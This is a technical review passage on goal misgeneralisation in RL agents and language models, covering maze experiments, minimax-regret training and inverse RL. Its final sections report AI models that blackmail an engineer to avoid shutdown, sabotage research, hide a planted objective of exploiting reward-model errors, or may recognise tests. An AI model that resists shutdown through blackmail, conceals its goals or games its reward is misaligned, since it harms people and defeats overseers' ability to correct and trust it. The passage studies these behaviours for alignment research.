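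They are equally doubtful about inspecting a network's internals. Different networks can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so there may be no common sign of that goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance. This result is a good reason not to expect a universal goal detector that reads weights. It has little bearing on the maze experiments, where the researchers studied the activations of one network and tested their interpretation by changing those activations.

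The best reply is that the scores are relative, but prediction needs only relative scores. Someone who wants to use the corridor policy in levels with coins in new places needs to know whether "reach the coin" or "go right" better predicts its behavior there. Once the candidates, the noise model and the levels are fixed, two testers who calculate correctly will get the same answer, and they can check it against held-out levels. Whether the policy pursues this coin or any coin matters only if it will encounter other coins, and in that case testers can include both objectives among the candidates.

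Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using the scores as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. Proponents of the scores had already conceded much of this. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may only mean that the tester measured the wrong variables.

So the objection rules out some uses of these scores. We can't conclude from any of them that a system has no goals, because the relevant goal may not have been a candidate. A regulator also can't set one threshold for all systems, because the maximum MEG grows with the number of decisions and the number of options at each. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch systems interact in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to them. That avoids choosing candidate objectives, but someone still has to choose which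 situations to simulate.

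## What decides which objective survives a change of inputs

A goal-directedness score describes a trained policy, but it doesn't explain why training produced one that goes right instead of one that goes to the coin, when both would have earned the same reward. Something other than the reward must have favoured one of them, and there are several candidates. Networks learn some features more easily than others, and some proxies give feedback sooner or more often than the intended objective. Earlier training can leave preferences behind, and the data may contain too few situations in which the proxy fails.

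### Training on a colour and a shape

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effects of features and training order on a large scale. They used reinforcement learning to train agents in small mazes with a goal object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object added 1 point, and every other step subtracted 0.1. "Go to crosses" and "go to red things" both fit this training perfectly.

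Each goal was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which was always red or black. The main analysis covers these 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For their modelling, Brown and Young added 190 agents whose training also included a worthless second object, for a total of 298.

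Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They used 24 objects, including some in a new colour (green) and two new shapes. Every agent played 100 rounds with each of the 276 possible pairs.

The agents' preferences between unfamiliar objects were mostly consistent, even though no reward in training had depended on them. An agent could instead have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To test consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent and assumed that the difference between two objects' scores determines how often the agent chooses one over the other. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Averaged over all 298 agents, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties,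 where the two choice rates differed by less than ten percentage points.

On average, shape influenced these preferences more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But the result depended on which two features were competing. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. This dependence on the particular features may partly explain why the agent in the earlier test by Langosco and colleagues chose a yellow gem over a red line.

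### Preferences left over from earlier training

An agent whose goal was first a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds after the second stage of training, which never rewarded either. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage agents. Agents whose first goal had a certain feature valued that feature much more than agents whose training differed only in that feature.

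When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Its preference for red already led it to the red cross, so it had little need to learn about the shape. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Order had no strong effect when the goals shared no features.

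### Latent policy gradients

To predict these preferences from an agent's training history, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It imitates training with ten hidden numbers, or latents, in place of the 4.8 million parameters of the real network. No maze is involved. The method works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten features, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere.
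2. Calculate the object's value, $v = \phi \cdot S w$. Here $w$ holds the latents, and the matrix $S$ determines how easily the agent learns each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another.
3. Convert values into choices. When there is one object, the agent reaches it with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ and otherwise reaches nothing.
4. Simulate a stage of training by changing $w$ in small steps to increase $p + \tau h(p)$. The entropy bonus $\tau h(p)$ stops the values from growing without limit.
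5. Start the next stage from the latents that the previous stage produced.

Brown and Young then compared the predicted choices with the real agents' choices and adjusted $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of the latents to improve the match. These comprise 57 adjustable numbers, which all 298 agents share.

For training without a second object, the direction of each step in $w$ is

$$\nabla_w = (1 - \tau v)\,p\,(1-p)\,S^{\top}\phi.$$

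The stage ends when $v$ reaches $1/\tau$, because the first bracket is then zero. Until then, $w$ always moves in the direction $S^{\top}\phi$. The points where the goal has the value $1/\tau$ form a flat surface (a line, if there are only two latents) perpendicular to $S^{\top}\phi$. A completed stage therefore projects the latents onto that surface, meaning it moves them to the nearest point on it. The next stage projects the result onto the surface for the next goal.

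The corridor needs only two latents, one for "coin" and one for "right-hand end". Suppose that the agent learns both features equally easily and that training stops when their values reach the line where they add up to 1. If both values start at 0, they move to the nearest point on that line, 0.5 and 0.5, so the agent values both features equally. If it learns about the right-hand end more easily, with $S$ containing 2 for that feature and 1 for the coin, the values become 0.8 for the right-hand end and 0.2 for the coin. But if an earlier stage with coins in many places has already given the coin a value of 1, the latents start on the line and don't move, so the agent never comes to value the right-hand end. Psychologists studying animal learning call this effect blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

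The strengths that Brown and Young fitted to their agents produce the same effects. This table shows the values the model gives to three features if the latents start at zero and every stage runs to completion (the fitted model starts slightly below zero and takes 100 steps per stage):

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
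| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After an agent trains on the red cross alone, about two-thirds of the goal's value comes from its shape. If the agent trains on the red diamond first, the value of the cross shape falls from 0.97 to 0.36 and the value of red more than doubles. The diamond shape keeps nearly all of its value from the first stage. All four agents would go to their final training goal equally reliably, since the values of its two features always add up to 1.43.

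### Predicting kinds of training the model has not seen

Brown and Young also fitted the model to one kind of training and used it to predict the results of another. The table shows the average difference between the predicted and actual choices, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Model | Fitted and tested on all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents | Fitted without a worthless object, tested with one |
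|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| The same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

A model fitted only to agents with a single goal predicted the two-stage agents about twice as well as uniform guessing. On the full data, no method that adds up the values of an object's features could score below 0.125, so the model achieved nearly 90% of the possible improvement over guessing.

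The earlier stages matter, because a model that uses only the last stage does much worse. The order of the stages adds little on average, although it has large effects on some agents. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not yet fully capture these effects.

The experiments used one network design, one training algorithm and one family of mazes, with at most two stages of training. The preference for shapes probably comes from the type of network, since earlier research had found the same bias in image classifiers of this type. Brown and Young trained each agent only once. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents can differ in their preferences when only the random seed changes, so part of the apparent effect of a particular training history may be chance. Chance affects the averages less because they combine many agents. It is also unclear how to apply the method to objectives that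 don't break down into a list of features, such as arranging the meeting that Alice would prefer.

### Proxies that give feedback sooner

A proxy may also have an advantage if it gives feedback sooner or more often than the intended objective. In a long corridor, the agent reaches the coin only once, at the end, but it can follow "go right" at every step. Training that rewards the whole successful round reinforces each step to the right. In the game with keys and chests, if chests are plentiful, nearly every key soon leads to a reward, so picking up keys looks valuable in itself.

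This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A controlled test would vary how often the proxy occurs and keep everything else the same. Langosco and colleagues changed the numbers of keys and chests only between training and testing. Their agents collected useless keys, as one would expect if frequent feedback had favoured the proxy, but they could also have done so because too few training mazes contained spare keys.

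### When the proxy rarely fails

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines what happens when training includes a few situations that distinguish between objectives. Reinforcement learning usually trains a policy to maximise the average reward over the training levels. If the coin is somewhere else in even one level, "go right" no longer achieves the highest possible average, so perfect training would rule it out, but real training is imperfect and may not.

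Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and the coin is at the right-hand end in 999 out of 1,000 levels. A policy that always goes right gets a perfect score in those levels and, at worst, 0 in the remaining one, so its average is at most 0.001 below the best possible. If training only guarantees an average within 0.01 of the best, that guarantee doesn't rule out this policy. In a new set of levels where the coin is always somewhere else, the policy could score 0 in every level.

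The paper proves the general version. Let $\alpha$ be the proportion of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can score badly on the true reward, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far below the best possible average reward training may stop. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy that training could produce pursues the proxy wherever the two objectives differ. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find such a policy, which depends on other influences, such as which features the network learns most easily.

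### Training against the largest loss

The paper's proposed remedy is to minimise the largest regret instead of maximising the average reward. The regret in a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best possible score there and the policy's score. With $V(\pi;\theta)$ as the policy's expected return, the two training objectives are

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[V(\pi;\theta)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\left[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\right].$$

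In practice, a second algorithm, the adversary, searches for levels where the current policy has high regret, and the policy then trains on those levels. In the example, the policy that always goes right has an average regret of 0.001 but a regret of 1 in the level with the moved coin. The adversary would keep choosing that level until the policy learned to go to the coin.

A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, the policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ in any level, however rare that level was in the original training data. Its average loss over any mixture of levels is therefore also at most $\varepsilon$.

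Maximising the lowest score would not work as well as minimising the highest regret. If a maze has no path to the coin, every policy scores 0 there, so an adversary that picks mazes with low scores would keep choosing it. An adversary that picks mazes with high regret would not choose it, because the best policy also scores 0 there, which makes the regret 0.

The guarantee holds only if the adversary can create the discriminating levels, the reward is correct in them, and the policy can see everything that matters. If a coin lies behind one of two identical doors and the player can open only one, every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 for at least one of the coin's two positions. A policy could then have a regret of up to 0.5 in levels where the coin is visible without increasing its worst-case regret.

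### How well this worked in mazes

The paper tested the theory in three maze games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, which appeared in six input channels to make it easier to learn about than the cheese. The third was a version of the keys and chests game. Discriminating levels made up between one in 100,000 and one in ten of the training data, with additional tests at zero and 100%.

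In the corner and key games, agents with ordinary training pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels were discriminating. About 1% was enough to prevent this in the dish game, and 2% had been enough in CoinRun. The theorem allows misgeneralisation when discriminating levels are rare but doesn't give a threshold, and there is no reason to expect one percentage to work for every task.

The two regret-based methods, PLR and ACCEL, keep a collection of levels with high estimated regret and train mainly on those. PLR can only reuse levels that have already come up, while ACCEL also makes small edits to them. In the corner game, every version of both methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the levels were discriminating.

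ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact regret, calculated by a program that solved each maze. It then avoided the proxy in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was discriminating. But such a program is seldom available outside simple games. The practical alternative is to use the highest score from any training attempt at a level as an estimate of the best possible score. In the key game, this made ACCEL worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely scores well by chance when there are only a few chests, so the estimated regret was low in the discriminating levels.

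The adversary also has to be able to find or create discriminating levels. When the training data contained none, PLR had none to reuse, and the edits allowed in the main experiments could not create any. In a further experiment, the allowed edits could, for example, move the cheese, and ACCEL could then prevent misgeneralisation even without discriminating levels in the original data. Such edits work only if the designer lets them change the feature that matters, much as methods that choose environments for an expert are limited by the list of environments. The designer needs a set of levels that includes situations where the proxy fails, but doesn't need to know the proxy in advance.

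### An agent whose objective is known can still be unpredictable

Even knowing an agent's objective completely may not be enough to predict its behaviour, because its choices also depend on what it believes its actions will do. Bellot and colleagues calculated how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment from its behaviour in the old one. They assume that the agent maximises its expected utility according to an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the old environment. The observer sees the same data, including the utility.

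The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the training data, 40% of patients have blood pressure within a certain range. A works for all of these patients, and B works for half of them. If every patient also takes a drug that keeps blood pressure within that range, which treatment will the AI choose?

The data show what happens to the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already in the range, but nobody has seen how the other 60% respond when theirs is in that range. Depending on what the AI's model predicts for that 60%, A could work for 40% to 100% of all patients and B for 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues give two models that both fit the data perfectly. In the first, A works for 80% of patients and B for 20%, and in the second, A works for 40% and B for 80%. The AI would choose A with the first model and B with the second, and an observer can't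 tell which model it has.

Sometimes the data are enough to rule out an action. If 90% of patients had been in the range to begin with, and each treatment's success rate among them had been the same, A would work for at least 90% of all patients and B for at most 55%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose B. With these success rates, the data rule out B whenever more than two-thirds of patients are already in the range. Data from several environments can narrow the possibilities further. But if the agent knows only that something about a variable will change, and not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can't rule out any action, however much data there is.

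These limits widen if the agent pursues a proxy. Suppose the AI pursues its own measure of health, which is good at least 90% of the time when the true outcome is good. In the original example, A could be worse than B by at most 40 percentage points, but for the proxy the bound is 64 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the true outcome, the bound is 100 points and the data are useless for predicting the choice. To use these results, a tester therefore has to assume some connection between the agent's objective and the one the tester can measure.

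All of this applies to an observer who has only behavioural data and a general assumption that the agent is rational. An observer who knows more about the agent's internal model, or has a good theory of how training forms preferences, can make narrower predictions, although that theory may fail for a different type of agent.

### When training is exactly ambiguous

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) concerns the choice between objectives rather than the agent's beliefs. It defines goal-environment ambiguity as the case where two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation, as they do in the original corridor. Suppose the second objective leads to very poor results in some situation outside training. The paper proves that a training method that may produce any agent that is optimal during training may then produce one that pursues the second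 objective in that situation.

The proof depends mainly on the assumption that training may produce *any* optimal agent. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, as Brown and Young's agents show, so the theorem doesn't imply that a bad result is likely, only that success in training can't rule it out. Adding one training level with the coin somewhere else would make a policy that always goes right suboptimal, but its average score could still be close enough to the best for training to produce it.

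The paper's main application is an AI that learns to answer questions from human feedback. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and all the labels used in training are right. The objectives "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would say" then fit the training data equally well. They lead to different answers when the code contains an error too subtle for the engineer to notice.

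If the engineer sometimes makes predictable mistakes during training, the two objectives no longer fit equally well. An AI that reproduces the mistakes scores higher than one that gives the correct answer, so better optimisation makes the problem worse. Minimax-regret training would not solve it either, because an adversary that looks for difficult code would still calculate regret from the engineer's labels.

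## Language models as experts and as learners

A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. It is also a policy, because it gives a probability to every possible next token. Some researchers have therefore used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from human writing and train a model with it, while others treat a trained model as the expert and infer a reward from what it writes.

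### Text as a decision process

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes how writing text fits the parts of a decision process. The table compares this account with the corridor.

| Part | Corridor | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The player's cell and the coin's cell | The text so far, including the prompt |
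| Action | Left or right | The next token |
| Dynamics | Where each step leads | The chosen token joins the end of the text |
| Starting states | The left-hand cell | The prompts that people send |
| End of the round | The player reaches the coin | The model writes an end-of-text token |
| Reward | The coin or the right-hand cell | Unknown |

If the text so far is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the next state is certain to be "The color of the sky is". The discount factor determines how much brevity matters. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a correct answer that takes 300 tokens keeps 74% of its value, and one that takes 3,000 tokens keeps 5%.

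Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text, is behaviour cloning with the writers as experts. Supervised fine-tuning continues training with the same loss on a smaller set of example answers. Unlike the single corridor expert, the writers had thousands of different objectives, and many of them made mistakes.

Known and deterministic dynamics remove several difficulties. The learner can generate as many continuations as it likes without a simulator. A token also has the same effect wherever the model writes it, so a recovered reward can't fail because the effects of actions have changed. These advantages hold only while the model writes alone. If it runs programs or talks to a user, part of the next state is text it did not choose, and nobody knows exactly how that text will depend on its actions.

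The number of states is a bigger problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible texts of ten tokens, so a model in use is nearly always in a state that no demonstration visited. Making the reward depend only on the state helped the simulated ant walk again after its legs changed, but it doesn't help here. The state is the text so far, which includes every token the model has chosen, so a reward for states can still score actions.

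A program can check a calculation or run code against tests, but Sun and van der Schaar point out that nobody has a formula for rewarding helpfulness or the quality of a summary. Developers often learn a reward from comparisons instead, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because comparisons also include worse answers, they can rule out rewards that fit a set of good demonstrations.

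### Replacing next-token imitation

Next-token training adjusts the probability of each token separately, without considering what the token leads to. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether IRL can do better on the same example answers. Their main method is a version of IQ-Learn, the soft-Q method that learns from fixed recordings. They rewrote its loss as

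$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\left(V(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma V(s')\right)^{2}\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary cloning loss, which is all that remains when $\lambda = 0$. The bracket in the second term is proportional to the reward that the network's outputs imply for the token, so the squared term penalises large implied rewards.

Adding 5 to all of a network's raw scores for the possible next tokens leaves the probabilities the same, so cloning ignores the scores' overall level. The level matters in the new loss because it determines $V(s)$, the soft value of the text so far. Suppose the expert's token has a probability of 0.5 (log probability −0.69), and let $V(s) = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. If the soft value after the token is 1.31, the bracket is zero. If it is 2, the bracket is −0.69, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty adds about 0.05 to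 the loss. Training on one token therefore also depends on the soft value the network assigns after that token.

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared this method with cloning and with GAIL on models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks included school mathematics problems, summaries of news articles and online posts, and translation. They measured the quality of the answers and how similar each model's answers were to one another. Variety matters for later training because people can't usefully compare two answers that are nearly the same.

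IRL's answers were as good as cloning's or slightly better, with the clearest gains in mathematics, and they were more varied. Adding an entropy bonus to cloning is a simpler way to get variety, but it reduced quality much more. In the summarising task, a bonus weight of 0.1 ruined the larger models trained by cloning or GAIL. For GAIL, the researchers started from a cloned model, added the cloning loss to keep training stable, and had to generate new text throughout, whereas the offline version of IQ-Learn needed only the example answers.

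The case for IRL here is that it imitates somewhat better with a modest amount of extra computation. That doesn't show that it recovers what the writers were trying to do. If every worked solution in the data is correct, "reach the right answer" and "write something in the form of a worked solution" fit the data equally well, and a penalty on large rewards doesn't favour the first. Wulfmeier and colleagues also analysed the rewards they recovered and found signs that these could help in later training with human feedback. But to separate the two objectives, a tester would have to score solutions that look right but contain an error.

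### Reconstructing the reward behind human-feedback training

Using a model trained with RLHF as the observed expert has an advantage: the researchers who trained it know which reward they used. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then tried to reconstruct the reward from the models' outputs.

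The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to recognise toxic comments, and use low toxicity as the true reward.
2. Train the language model on that reward with reinforcement learning.
3. Pair non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs that the original model wrote for the same prompts.
4. Find weights $w$ and $b$ such that $\hat{R}(o) = w^{\top}h(o) + b$ scores the non-toxic output higher in each pair.

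Here $h(o)$ is the original model's internal representation of the output $o$. If $x$ is the non-toxic output's score minus the toxic one's, the loss is $-x$ when $x$ is positive and $-2x$ when it is negative, so ranking a pair wrongly raises the loss twice as much as ranking it correctly by the same margin lowers it. The general algorithm also limits the length of the weight vector, as Abbeel and Ng's method does.

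In a small demonstration, the 70-million-parameter model completed 250 sentences of the form "The [person or thing] is [adjective]". The recovered reward classified the adjectives with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. Its rank correlation with the true scores was 0.40, where 1 means identical order. Adding toxic examples improved the reward, but adding non-toxic examples made its precision and ranking worse, possibly because they resembled one another and carried little new information.

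In the main experiments, which used longer text, the recovered rewards classified toxicity with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger (the paper's abstract gives a lower figure, "up to 85%", for predicting human preferences). On toxicity benchmarks, language models newly trained on the recovered rewards did about as well as, or better than, those trained on the original reward.

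These numbers are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem. Both recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the reward used in training, so they can't be copies of it. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes, and an auditor would want to know about the original reward's mistakes in particular, because a model trained on that reward would have learned to exploit them.

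Another weakness of step 3 is that the researchers chose the pairs by toxicity. Suppose the trained model had learned to write short, bland sentences that were non-toxic only as a side effect. The pairs would still consist of non-toxic and toxic text, and the recovered reward would still classify toxicity well. A useful control would be to train a second model on a different reward, such as brevity, and see whether the same procedure gives a different result. Joselowitz and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards fit the same outputs and present this as one of the vulnerabilities their method exposes. Preferring a wide gap between the pairs selects one of these rewards, but as with the linear programs, the criterion determines the choice rather than the model's behaviour.

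### Honesty, kindness and a bad cake

An observer can learn more from the same amount of behaviour when there are fewer candidate rewards. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reduces the unknown part of the reward to a few numbers by using a model of polite speech that psychologists had fitted to people.

In each scenario, somebody asks for an opinion on, for example, a cake. The speaker privately rates it from one to five stars and then picks one of eight remarks, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The model gives the probability of remark $u$ when the true rating is $s$ as

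$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\alpha\left[\omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}\right]\right).$$

This is Boltzmann choice with three features. $U_{\text{inf}}$ is the logarithm of the probability that a listener infers the true rating, and $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the rating the listener will infer on average. $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well the remark makes the speaker appear to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. Murthy and colleagues inferred the weights with the same kind of Bayesian calculation that Ramachandran and Amir used.

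Suppose, for illustration, that a cake deserves one star, and that a listener who hears "terrible" gives one star a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. After hearing "not amazing", the listener gives one star a probability of 0.3 and expects 2.5 stars. "Terrible" is better by 0.98 for informing the listener and worse by 1.3 for kindness. If we ignore the speaker's concern for appearances, the speaker will usually say "terrible" only if $\omega_{\text{inf}}$ is more than about 1.3 times $\omega_{\text{soc}}$. The choice of remark about a bad cake therefore helps distinguish between possible weights, whereas with a five-star cake, "amazing" is both the most informative remark and the kindest, so the choice reveals little about them.

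Murthy and colleagues also asked each language model separately whether a speaker who gave a certain rating thought the cake was, say, "amazing". The answers show how the model understands the words. Without them, an observer might mistake an unusual understanding of "not amazing" for an unusual concern with kindness.

They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no extra reasoning, a small amount and a medium amount. The versions that reasoned gave more weight to information than to kindness. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected direction, and further than the same instructions had shifted people's. On held-out answers, the fitted weights had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. The fitted weights therefore capture something about the models' answers, but random weights are a weak baseline. Comparing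 the fit with a table of each model's most common remark for each rating would have shown whether the three features explain anything beyond that table.

A second experiment tracked the weights through training in eight versions, one for each combination of two base models, two sets of human or synthetic feedback and two training algorithms. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of feedback training. The base model appeared to affect the final weights more than the feedback or algorithm did, which fits the finding that maze agents keep preferences from earlier training.

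Some of the questions were about what a *speaker* would say, so the answers may be predictions about people rather than evidence of the model's own priorities. The researchers therefore also worded the questions in the first and second person. Even so, choosing a remark about an imaginary cake is very different from telling a user that months of work have failed.

### A useless key

Arghal and colleagues, whose decoded maps were discussed earlier, studied a language model as an agent. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and varied in their number of walls. The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

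They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, the key had no use, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of rounds. About 3% of its moves were mistakes, and three-quarters of those led towards the key. On another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected it in 67% of rounds. It reached the goal less often than on the same grid without a key (71% against 76%), but with at most 100 rounds of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

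The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained also collected useless keys, but their training rewards offered an obvious explanation. Nobody had rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for collecting keys on these grids. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and that the instruction in the prompt did not always override this association. If so, a tester can't list the likely proxies from the fine-tuning data alone, because some may come from pretraining.

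A small network, called a probe, decoded maps of the grid from the agent's activations and correctly identified what a square contained about 70% of the time. The researchers worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map, so a faulty map may explain many of the mistakes.

That figure warrants caution because two of the four possible moves often bring an agent closer to a goal, so a fair share of mistakes would be optimal on *any* wrong map. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves better overall, with 87% optimal on it and 82.5% optimal on the decoded map. The decoded maps did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed for several likely positions of the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal for any agent.

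Changing the agent's moves by editing its activations would be stronger evidence. Researchers steered the maze agent this way by editing one number. Here, editing a single layer at the tokens the probe had read did not change the agent's moves. Only editing all layers at once did, either at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the answer. The probe shows that information about the map is present at the tokens it read, but not that the agent uses it there.

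### Planting an objective and looking for it

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately hid an objective in a model so that investigators' conclusions could be checked against it, which none of the studies above could do. They trained the model to pursue high scores from the reward models used in its training, including by exploiting those models' errors, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

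Three of the four teams found the model's objective. They searched the training data, examined the model's internal features and used prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team failed; it could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data. This result fits the limits on learning from behaviour alone, but only one team worked without that access, so its luck or skill may also have played a part.

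A planted objective is probably easier to find than one that arises by accident. The researchers planted this one partly by training the model on documents that describe the reward models' errors, so a team with access to the training data could read about the errors directly. A corridor policy that learned to go right would have no such documents in its training data. The audit is therefore a better test of investigators' methods than of how often they would succeed on an ordinary model.

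### Training on the test or on the reasons

Developers also face the opposite task of training a model to pursue an objective they already have in mind, even in situations the training data did not include. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Earlier tests had placed models in fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something unethical. In one, the agent learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed the engineer.

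The most direct remedy was to train the model on dilemmas similar to those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The model's average rate of misconduct in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then added an instruction to think carefully about ethics and openness when generating the example answers, and removed it before training. The assistant's actions in the examples were as acceptable as before, but it now explained more often why it would not take the unethical option. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

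Including reasons in the demonstrations may help by making them less ambiguous. Two assistants might both decline to blackmail someone, one on principle and the other because it expects to be caught, but they would explain their refusals differently. For a language model, the explanation is a further series of actions to imitate, so a policy has to match both the refusals and the explanations to fit the data. The model could still learn to produce good explanations that have little influence on what it does elsewhere, which only tests unlike the training examples can reveal.

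Training on dilemmas like those in the original test did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the original test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes the test less able to detect a problem that remains.

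In another set of examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. These examples were much less like the test, since the assistant takes no action and faces no temptation. Yet training on 3 million tokens of them reduced misconduct as much as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model did best in the separate audit.

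Most of the effect depended on the quality of the answers. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. The subject of the examples was therefore not enough on its own, and some of the advantage over the test-like dilemmas may come from more careful answers rather than the change of situation.

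Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents instead of example conversations. Some documents discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories were written to match the blackmail test. Together, the two kinds of documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the improvement from constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

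The researchers' explanation is that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so when a test gave the model tools and a dramatic situation, it drew on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding lists of unneeded tools and more varied instructions to the training conversations also made the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improve faster, presumably because tools no longer made a situation look unlike training.

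These tests measure how often a model misbehaves, not what its objective is. A rate near zero could come from a model that objects to blackmail or from one that recognises the scenario as a test. The models in the experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so they could not have read about them, but they might still have found the situations artificial. The beliefs a trained model attributes to Claude also differ from those it reports as its own, and this gap is unexplained. Kutasov and colleagues found it even in Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail tests.

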